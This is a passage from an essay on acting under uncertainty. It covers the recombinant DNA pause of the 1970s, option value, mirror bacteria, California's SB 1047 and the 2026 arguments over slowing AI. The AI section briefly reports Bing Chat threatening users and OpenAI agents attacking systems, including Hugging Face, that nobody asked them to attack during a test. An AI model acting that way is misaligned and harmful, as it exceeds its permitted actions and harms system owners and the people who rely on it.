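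Systematic effects, by contrast, grow in proportion to the number of children saved. If each child saved adds between −2 and +2 lives through changes in population, a million children add between −2 million and +2 million. The foreseeable benefit is still only half the possible harm, as it was for one child. So Cowen's reply is strong against the accidents of history that worried Lenman, but weak against Greaves's complex cases.

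His reasoning should also apply to large foreseeable harms, so it is hard to reconcile with his 2023 case for going ahead with AI, unless extinction is not a foreseeable harm. Whether extinction is foreseeable depends on the evidence for the danger, not on the unknown effects of preventing it.

### An asteroid and a city

Suppose astronomers calculate that an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting a city and killing a million people. A spacecraft could push it aside, which would save 100,000 lives on average.

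| View | The forecast | Launching the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Lenman | Keeps its force | Total consequences give no usable guidance, so the case rests on other duties |
| Greaves, if the remote effects are symmetrical | Keeps its force | Keeps its force |
| Cowen in 2006 | Keeps its force | Keeps its force, because the foreseeable benefit is so large |
| Maximality with wide ranges | Keeps its force | Allowed but not required |
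| DiGiovanni | Keeps its force | No impartial reason for or against, though other values may support it |

The forecast holds on every view because astronomers can predict the impact without knowing what the survivors' descendants will do. Unknown possibilities would weaken the forecast itself only if they affected whether the asteroid hits. That is a small worry with asteroids and a larger one with technologies that nobody has built yet.

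The effects of saving the city are as complex as those of malaria nets, since a million survivors also change the size of the population. Someone who thinks cluelessness removes the reason to buy nets should think it also removes the reason to launch the spacecraft. Hardly anyone would accept that. The government should launch whether one takes this as evidence against maximality or as a sign that people's reasons for saving a city have little to do with the total good of the universe.

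The symmetry objection implies that someone who opposed the launch could not appeal to cluelessness either. The opponent could cite the mission's cost, which is foreseeable, but the effect on the million people in the city is also foreseeable.

An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would also raise the question of whether humanity's future will be good on the whole. DiGiovanni thinks nobody is in a position to say. But nearly everyone alive now would rather not die in an impact, so a government could decide to deflect the asteroid for their sake without answering that question.

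## The recombinant DNA restrictions of 1974 to 1976: pausing in order to learn

The astronomers in the asteroid example know what they are trying to prevent, but in July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments because nobody knew what the experiments would do. The scientists wanted time to find out whether the work was dangerous, and were not refusing it for good, as Greenpeace later refused GM crops.

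The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. Enzymes can cut open a plasmid and cut a gene out of another organism, such as a frog, leaving ends that stick together. A bacterium can then take up the enlarged loop and copy it each time the cell divides. The foreign DNA makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total DNA, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

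### The Berg letter

The first alarm was over an experiment planned in 1971 by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. She intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard of the plan and urged Berg to stop, because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he postponed the experiment after consulting other scientists.

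Several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. The information available by 1973 did not suggest any change in their cancer rates, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). This was reassuring about the virus, but it did not show what would happen if gut bacteria kept copying the virus's genes.

By 1973 other researchers had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. In the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would link DNA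 from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also wanted scientists to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop.

The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would hold up worthwhile work. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards. Berg later told Discover that the group "didn't really know if there is any danger".

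The signatories faced mostly uncertainty rather than unawareness, since they could describe what might go wrong but not how likely it was. The public debate soon included vaguer fears. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* distinguishes the immediate risk from particular new organisms from a more conjectural risk that interfering with evolution would eventually lead to disasters nobody could foresee.

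| Concern | How specific it was | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria gain toxins or antibiotic resistance and pass them on | Named, with a known mechanism | The danger is real for some microbes, and NIH still requires special approval for some of these experiments |
| Gut bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses cause cancer | Named, with a speculative mechanism | Viral DNA infected mice far less readily than the virus did |
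| A harmless laboratory strain turns into an epidemic disease | Feared, with no clear account of how | Experts on infection judged that this could not happen to the usual strain |
| Moving genes between species upsets evolution | Feared, with no mechanism | Genes move between species in nature too |

The concern with the best-understood mechanism has lasted longest.

### The Asilomar meeting

Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end it. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now called for the pause to end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Little had changed, because nobody had yet collected good evidence about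 the hazards.

Fredrickson points out that the experiments people thought dangerous were the ones that would eventually supply the answers. Doug Parr of Greenpeace later made a similar complaint about field trials of GM crops. *Trust in Science*, an article about gene editing, describes the problem as how to study a technology's dangers without violating the precaution that led people to ban it.

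The scientists at Asilomar relied on containment to limit the risks. Physical containment uses equipment such as filters, safety cabinets and airlocks to keep organisms in the laboratory. Biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted at the meeting, uses bacteria that cannot survive outside it. Researchers can, for example, make a strain depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature or make it sensitive to sunlight and bile.

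Biological containment works against some hazards that nobody has identified. If a bacterium dies soon after it leaves the laboratory, it will not cause an epidemic, even one that nobody foresaw. Taleb and colleagues' test of whether harm can spread through a whole system relies on the same idea. Containment could still fail if a dying bacterium passed its DNA to a hardier one, so the scientists also wanted plasmids that would not transfer.

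The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | People can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
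| Low | It creates a new kind of organism that is unlikely to be much more harmful | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | It may well create a harmful organism | Low air pressure to keep germs in, and weakened bacteria |
| High | It could create an organism that does severe harm | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, and weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

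They wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, including those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Protection was to be strictest at first, and people would then revise it up or down as they learned more. They also listed questions for research, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors and whether foreign DNA makes them hardier. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the statement.

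### The 1976 guidelines

NIH issued guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set three levels of biological containment and four of physical containment, from P1, which resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the rules bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

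The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to go further. It called for a halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied the question. The panel included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions.

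The national rules soon looked too strict. Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time, says in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. He regrets that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted more experts on infection. Most experiments used a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, and those experts knew how unlikely it was to start an epidemic. At a workshop in June 1977, the experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

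Part of the ignorance of 1974 was therefore what the European Environment Agency calls institutional ignorance, as with the petrol additive MTBE. Two British researchers had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. A pause can also help with this kind of ignorance, but only if people use it to consult the right experts.

Other knowledge came from new experiments. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) studied a virus that causes tumours in rodents. When injected into mice, its bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective at causing infection than the intact virus. Animals that ate small amounts of the DNA did not become infected. These experiments tested only DNA on its own, and some critics thought that other results from the same line of research pointed to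 danger.

Recombinant DNA research also helped biologists discover that stretches of noncoding DNA interrupt most animal genes. Animal cells edit out the interruptions, but bacteria generally cannot, so an animal gene taken straight from a chromosome will seldom work in bacteria. This counted in favour of going ahead with the research, but nobody could have foreseen it in 1974.

Some opponents tried to stop the risk research too. In *Mack v. Califano* (1978), a federal court refused to block an experiment at Fort Detrick in Maryland that would test the hazards of recombinant DNA. Like the later Philippine ban on field tests of GM crops, an injunction would have made it harder to find out whether the worry was justified.

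NIH relaxed the rules in stages. A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered the required containment and exempted the experiments that seemed safest. A year later NIH eased the rules for many experiments with the E. coli strain K-12, which researchers used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12. Two scientists proposed making the whole code voluntary, but NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the remaining rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools had added some to their courses. They knew of no documented hazard to public health after millions of experiments.

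That record shows that the danger was much smaller than many people had feared, but it does not show that the pause was foolish. Nobody had the record in 1974, and researchers did the early experiments in it under containment. In a 1977 interview quoted by Distillations, Berg said "it was the right thing to do" in that time and place, but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

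### What the delay cost

The original pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. The restrictions that followed lasted longer and hindered research more, though they probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how the restrictions affected research. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. Herbert Boyer, who had founded Genentech with Robert Swanson in 1976, did not want to work in one, so he arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead. The strictest rules did not cover it because they were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. Yi quotes one of the chemists as saying the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The rules therefore pushed Genentech towards a successful method with fewer unknowns.

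Not everyone complied with the restrictions. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the clones for some weeks after discovering the breach, and eventually destroyed them.

Human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a delay of a year or two harmed them less than it would have harmed people with an untreatable disease. The rules were only one cause of delay. Berg and Singer say that useful products took longer than expected because genes were harder to manipulate than scientists had thought.

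### Option value

In the year of the Berg letter, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published a general argument for this kind of waiting. They showed that when a decision cannot be undone and people expect to learn more, giving up some immediate benefit to keep the choice open can be worthwhile, even for people who do not dislike risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*.

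Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of yielding 100 and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 800. The expected value of going ahead is 90 − 80, or 10, so someone who had to decide immediately should go ahead. Now suppose that person could wait first, losing 5 by the delay, and abandon the technology if it turned out to be dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
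| Go ahead now | 90 − 80 | 10 |
| Wait, if waiting always reveals the hazard | 90 − 5 | 85 |
| Wait, if waiting reveals the hazard half the time | 90 − 40 − 5 | 45 |
| Wait, if waiting reveals nothing | 90 − 80 − 5 | 5 |

Waiting is better than going ahead if it has more than a 1 in 16 chance of revealing a hazard that exists. The research does not have to be very good, because the loss it could prevent is so much larger than the loss from delay.

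The case for waiting is also weaker when the harm is reversible. If people could notice the harm early and stop after losing only 80, going ahead would be worth 82, and they would learn about the danger by using the technology. Waiting would be worth 85 at best, and 81 if it revealed the hazard half the time. Waiting must also leave the choice open, which it does not do for a patient who dies before a treatment arrives.

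So people's inability to foresee a technology's effects is a good argument against a pause only if the pause would teach them too little to justify it. (The economist Robin Hanson claims that people would learn little from a pause on AI.) Waiting cannot reveal an impact that is strictly unknowable, but people rarely know in advance which questions are unanswerable, and biologists answered several of the questions from Asilomar within five years.

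The case also shows that waiting may not be enough. The seven-month pause itself produced little evidence about the hazards. The scientists learned much more afterwards, from contained experiments and from people who already understood infection. A government that stops a technology without paying anyone to study it may end up with the 5 in the last row of the table.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to act. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Chlorofluorocarbons are an example, since refrigerators and spray cans worldwide contained them before anyone suspected the danger to ozone.

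Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct and watching for mistakes to catch them early. He did not expect better forecasting to resolve the dilemma. Berg's committee acted while recombinant DNA was still easy to control, before there was an industry to object. The later system of graded containment let scientists gather evidence without giving up that control.

The usual objection to a pause is that temporary restrictions become permanent. Restrictions can be hard to change once people have built committees and careers around them, and people who would have benefited from a banned technology may never know it. The 1976 guidelines partly support this objection. NIH had promised to revise them often but set no procedure for doing so, and Fredrickson says the rules were "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The 1978 version included a procedure, and NIH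 then revised the rules about every three months. According to Talbot, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. None became law, which probably made it easier to relax the rules later.

Other restrictions lasted much longer. In the 1970s the American government required a federal ethics board to review any project on in vitro fertilisation before funding it. The board ended in 1980 and nobody replaced it, so the review requirement became a ban on funding that lasted until 1993. Berg and Singer complain that officials sometimes leave strict rules in place after a risk is known to be minimal.

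This objection is weaker the more informative the pause is. Suppose that, in the example above, a pause might never end, whatever people learn. If waiting would always reveal the hazard, pausing is better than going ahead unless the chance of a permanent ban is above 83%. If waiting would reveal the hazard only one time in ten, going ahead is better once that chance reaches 17%. A government can reduce the chance of a permanent ban by setting a date on which the restriction lapses unless renewed, or by saying beforehand what evidence would end it.

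### Mirror bacteria

In the December 2024 *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria at all. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for instance, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form. Nobody has made one, and Adamala and her co-authors, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, thought it would take at least a decade.

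They base their warning on a mechanism, not on ignorance. Immune systems recognise germs by the shapes of their molecules, and much of the response depends on enzymes that cut up a germ's proteins. These enzymes fit ordinary proteins and work very badly on mirror ones. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria could probably not digest them. A mirror bacterium could live on nutrients that have no left or right form, such as glycerol. They conclude that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems with little to stop it.

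The evidence comes from mirror molecules, ordinary bacteria, and people whose immune systems lack some component. Nobody has tested a complete mirror organism. Such an organism could use only a few nutrients, so it might grow too slowly to do much damage. Researchers know more about how the harm would happen than about how likely it is.

They still prefer refusal to a trial under containment. At Asilomar, scientists could rely on weakened bacteria because ordinary *E. coli* already faces competitors, predators and immune systems. A mirror bacterium might escape most of these. Researchers could make a mirror strain that depends on a laboratory nutrient, but the safeguard might fail, and anyone who learned to make the weakened strain would be close to knowing how to make a hardy one.

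The option value example shows when this reasoning is right. Suppose an organism has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a trial would reveal any hazard but give a dangerous organism a 1% chance of escaping. If an escape would cause a loss of 800, the trial adds an expected loss of only 0.8. If it would cause a loss of 800,000, the trial adds an expected loss of 800, eight times the most the technology could yield, so the trial would be too dangerous even though it would be completely informative.

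Scientists can learn about mirror bacteria without making them. Immunologists can expose cells to mirror proteins, and microbiologists can see how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no left or right form. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" opposed making mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, whereas Peter Melchett's opposition to GM crops had no such condition.

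Refusing to make mirror organisms also gives up little, because the likely benefits come mostly from mirror molecules, which might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already make these molecules without living cells, and the paper does not call for that work to stop.

Scientists continued the discussion in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The hard question is how far short of a living cell researchers should stop. A mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machine that builds a cell's proteins, would help chemists make long mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. If laboratories and companies come to rely on mirror ribosomes, it will be harder to persuade them to stop there.

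## SB 1047 and the 2026 calls to slow AI: how much evidence to demand

Biologists can study mirror molecules before anyone makes a mirror bacterium, but a larger AI system is harder to test before someone builds it. California's legislators still had to decide in 2024 whether to regulate such systems. They passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Supporters and opponents both admitted that they did not know what advanced AI would do, but they disagreed about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it makes rules.

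### What the bill would have required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to AI models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million in computing. Before training one, developers would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, they would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", keep records that let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. They could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

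Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and it would have barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

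SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, a standard that courts already apply to drivers and doctors. Opponents often claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could lead to catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* lists this among the false claims about the bill. Such a duty would have resembled the literal reading of the Wingspread statement, which no new activity can satisfy.

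### Models "not yet known to exist"

The best-known description of the bill's subject, models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", came from its supporters. It appears in *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June, which says the bill aimed to prevent catastrophes from such models. The bill's threshold was about ten times the computing power anyone had used to train a model. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the phrase with approval and argues that the precautionary principle obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though nobody knows how likely it is.

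Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination (CalChamber 2024, the newsletter of a business group that also opposed the bill). Google, Meta and OpenAI objected too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the companies and their trade associations thought California should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than how developers build it.

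People can identify possible harms from a model before it exists. SB 1047 listed the harms it was meant to prevent, and researchers could already describe how a model might contribute to them, so the problem was mostly uncertainty about those harms rather than unawareness of them. Building inspectors can check plans for unbuilt houses using tested theories of how beams fail, but AI developers have no comparable theory of what a larger model will be able to do. The committee admitted that models above the threshold might be completely harmless and that smaller ones might become dangerous, so it wanted officials to be able to change the threshold from 2027.

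The final clause, on comparable harms, could cover a disaster that nobody had thought of. A developer could hardly have tested for one, but could have prepared for it by keeping the ability to shut the model down.

An earlier draft of the bill exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce rightly objected that nobody can test a model before training it. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and dropped it. The final bill put the main assessment after training and before release.

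Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI's Grok 3 passed the bill's threshold of 10^26 training calculations. xAI released the model in February 2025, five months after the veto, and no mass casualties followed. That is some evidence that models of this size were less dangerous than the threshold implied, but it is little evidence about models a hundred times larger.

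### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that any California AI law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

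Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve.

It is hard to see what evidence would have satisfied Newsom. He asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, roughly a study of how their abilities are growing, but officials would still have had to extrapolate from it to models that nobody had built. His worry about small models was also a forecast of a danger that nobody had observed. It may well have been correct, but it supports a broader law than SB 1047. His point about basic tasks supports a narrower law, because if a company uses a very large model only to sort its customers' emails, the model's size is a poor guide to the danger, unless someone steals the model or it can do more than the company knows.

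Many people shared Newsom's demand for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and criticises several versions of it. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to existing rules until people understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only before policies that commit a government heavily.

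### Narayanan and Kapoor on probabilities

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most careful argument for putting evidence first, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and, for example, don't spend much on preparing for an alien invasion.

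Narayanan and Kapoor consider what could justify a particular probability of AI catastrophe. No past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI to supply a frequency, and no theory of AI is as well tested as the one astronomers use for asteroids. That leaves forecasters' judgement. People can check how well forecasters predict elections because there are many elections, but forecasters have no track record of predicting extinctions.

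Forecasters also disagree widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither figure deserves much trust, but whether that matters depends on the policy. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. A measure is worth taking if, on average, it prevents more loss than it causes.

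| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Chance of catastrophe above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Annual audits | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| A long slowdown | 300 | 50% | 6% |

If the superforecasters' figure is right, only the reports are worth having. If the experts' figure is right, the audits are worth having too, and if Scott Alexander's 33% is right, so is the slowdown. A government that can't choose among these figures can still require the reports, but it needs much better evidence before it imposes the slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

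Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, he asked, how can anyone be confident that restrictions would raise it? He added that this did not show that governments should impose restrictions either. This symmetry objection is correct as a reply to the argument from unreliable probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor can still defend their claim on other grounds, such as the danger of a few companies controlling a powerful technology, but that defense relies on a forecast about politics.

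### Resilience

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, rather than restriction, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. A city can store vaccines, for example, and a hospital can keep paper records in case its computers fail. The paper also treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

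They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A restriction that stops 90% of dangerous attempts would let 10% through, while four defences that each stop half would let only 6.25% through if they failed independently. But if whatever defeats one defence also defeats the others, half of the attempts would succeed.

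Resilience is attractive when people expect surprises, because many defences work against dangers nobody has identified. Spare hospital beds, for example, are useful in an epidemic of any disease. Resilience is much less useful against ruin in Taleb's sense, because defences that help people recover work only if enough people survive. Governments can also combine restriction with resilience. A restriction that stops 90% of attempts, followed by the four independent defences, would let through about 0.6%.

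Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been slow to invest in resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they attribute this partly to rigidity in the American federal government. A rule for a few AI companies is also easier to justify than a programme for the whole of society. They warn that a government that neglects resilience will eventually have to take extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. Their preferred policy therefore depends on officials preparing for dangers before they occur.

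### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think demanding too much evidence can stop people from gathering it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it to themselves. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so outside researchers could learn little from it.

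They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. SB 1047 contained both kinds. They accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because it will help people understand the danger.

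| Provision of SB 1047 | Kind of rule | Evidence it would have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocols | Process | How developers test for dangers and plan to limit them |
| Detailed records of tests | Process | Results that others can try to repeat |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Process | How often models misbehave, and how often thieves get hold of them |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Process | Problems that managers might prefer to hide |
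| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Substantive | Very little |

So Newsom's demand for evidence was a better argument against the last provision than against the other four. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process rules of this kind, including registration of large models and outside risk assessments. None of them depends on a list of dangers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute to study AI, while the European Union had fully adopted nine.

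They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. People can abuse a demand for evidence, but the comparison is unfair to some who demand evidence about AI. By 1965, when a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", several large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI could cause mass casualties.

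The case for process rules is strong, but Casper and colleagues understate their cost. They call the cost of requiring some companies to register unnecessarily "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form but less so for annual audits. Rules that make companies report only dangers would also give officials one-sided evidence. Officials would read about every incident but might never hear about patients who would have benefited from a product that a cautious company withdrew. A government could correct for this by also collecting evidence about benefits and delays.

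Another worry is that process rules lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information the process rules produced persuaded people that stricter rules were necessary, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. That is a good answer if the original rules are easy to repeal. But rules can outlast the evidence for them, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did before officials eventually relaxed them.

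In 2025 California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that acting early on limited evidence might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. According to the committee, the legislature dropped independent audits and applied the strictest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. It kept incident reports and protection for employees who report dangers. The new law is therefore close to what Casper and colleagues recommend, though weaker.

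### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

According to The Irish Times, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave two main reasons for his September 2026 call to slow AI. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that leading companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. President Trump was unmoved and stressed competition with China.

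METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model doing things no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Anyone who doubted in 2024 that models would do such things should have changed their mind. But nobody died, so someone who wanted evidence of mass casualties could still say there was none. People who ask for more evidence should therefore say beforehand what would be enough.

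In an Irish Times column, Martin Wolf of the Financial Times treats unknown risk as a reason to slow down. He thinks rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough, so people can agree with him without fearing extinction. He notes that cynics suspect AI executives of wanting to save money, form a cartel or avoid outside regulation. Whatever the executives' motives, he says, governments are right to regulate other industries that can do enormous damage, such as banking and nuclear power.

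Wolf sketches three possible futures. The worries may turn out to be exaggerated, or people may survive a disaster and respond with strict regulation, as Britain did for medicines after thalidomide in the 1960s. In the third, the disaster is too large for people to survive and regulate afterwards. He expects governments to do little and hope for the best. If the third future is possible, he has a good argument for acting before a disaster, but the effects of a slowdown are uncertain too. He doesn't estimate what it would cost or how much danger it would remove, and choosing between a slowdown and the cheaper measures in the table above requires at least rough estimates of both.

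### Hanson's record of blocked changes

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson opposes pausing AI. He says the world has been through many huge changes, most of them unprecedented in some way. People who feared disaster often managed to block such a change in a large region for a time, and he says this went quite badly for those regions on average. He accepts that each change probably carried a risk of huge losses, but he wants concrete reasons to think AI is worse than the changes people blocked.

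Hanson explicitly rejects the claim that AI is beyond forecasting. His argument requires this, because if nobody could predict anything about AI, we could learn nothing about it from the record of earlier changes. Rejecting the claim makes his argument more consistent than Tyler Cowen's, and also easier to challenge with evidence. He expects AI systems to inherit human values because developers train them on human writing, and compares them to descendants who will disagree with us and win their conflicts with us but probably won't kill us. Researchers can look for evidence against this specific forecast in the behaviour of existing systems.

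The record Hanson relies on is less clear than he suggests. When one region blocks a technology, part of the harm comes from falling behind neighbours that keep using it and grow richer or stronger. If every country slowed down together, none would fall behind, though all would give up some benefits. Some refusals also went well. In the early 1960s an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval of thalidomide while other countries sold it. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, very few of them in the United States. Hanson could answer with nuclear power, since countries that turned against it often burned more coal. Estimating the average effect of refusing a technology would require counting many such cases, including the small ones.

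Hanson also says that nobody has seen a committee with the power to block a change until it seemed good and then allow it. Drug regulators routinely do this for single products, and the National Institutes of Health did something similar with recombinant DNA. A worldwide pause on AI would need much greater powers than either, which Hanson finds frightening. This objection is stronger than his first, because a body that could inspect every large data centre in the world could also do a great deal of harm. He would rather make developers liable for the worst outcomes and insure workers against losing their jobs.

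His remaining objection is that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so a pause would have little option value. This is a much stronger argument against stopping all work than against releasing models more slowly while researchers study existing ones.

### Past false alarms

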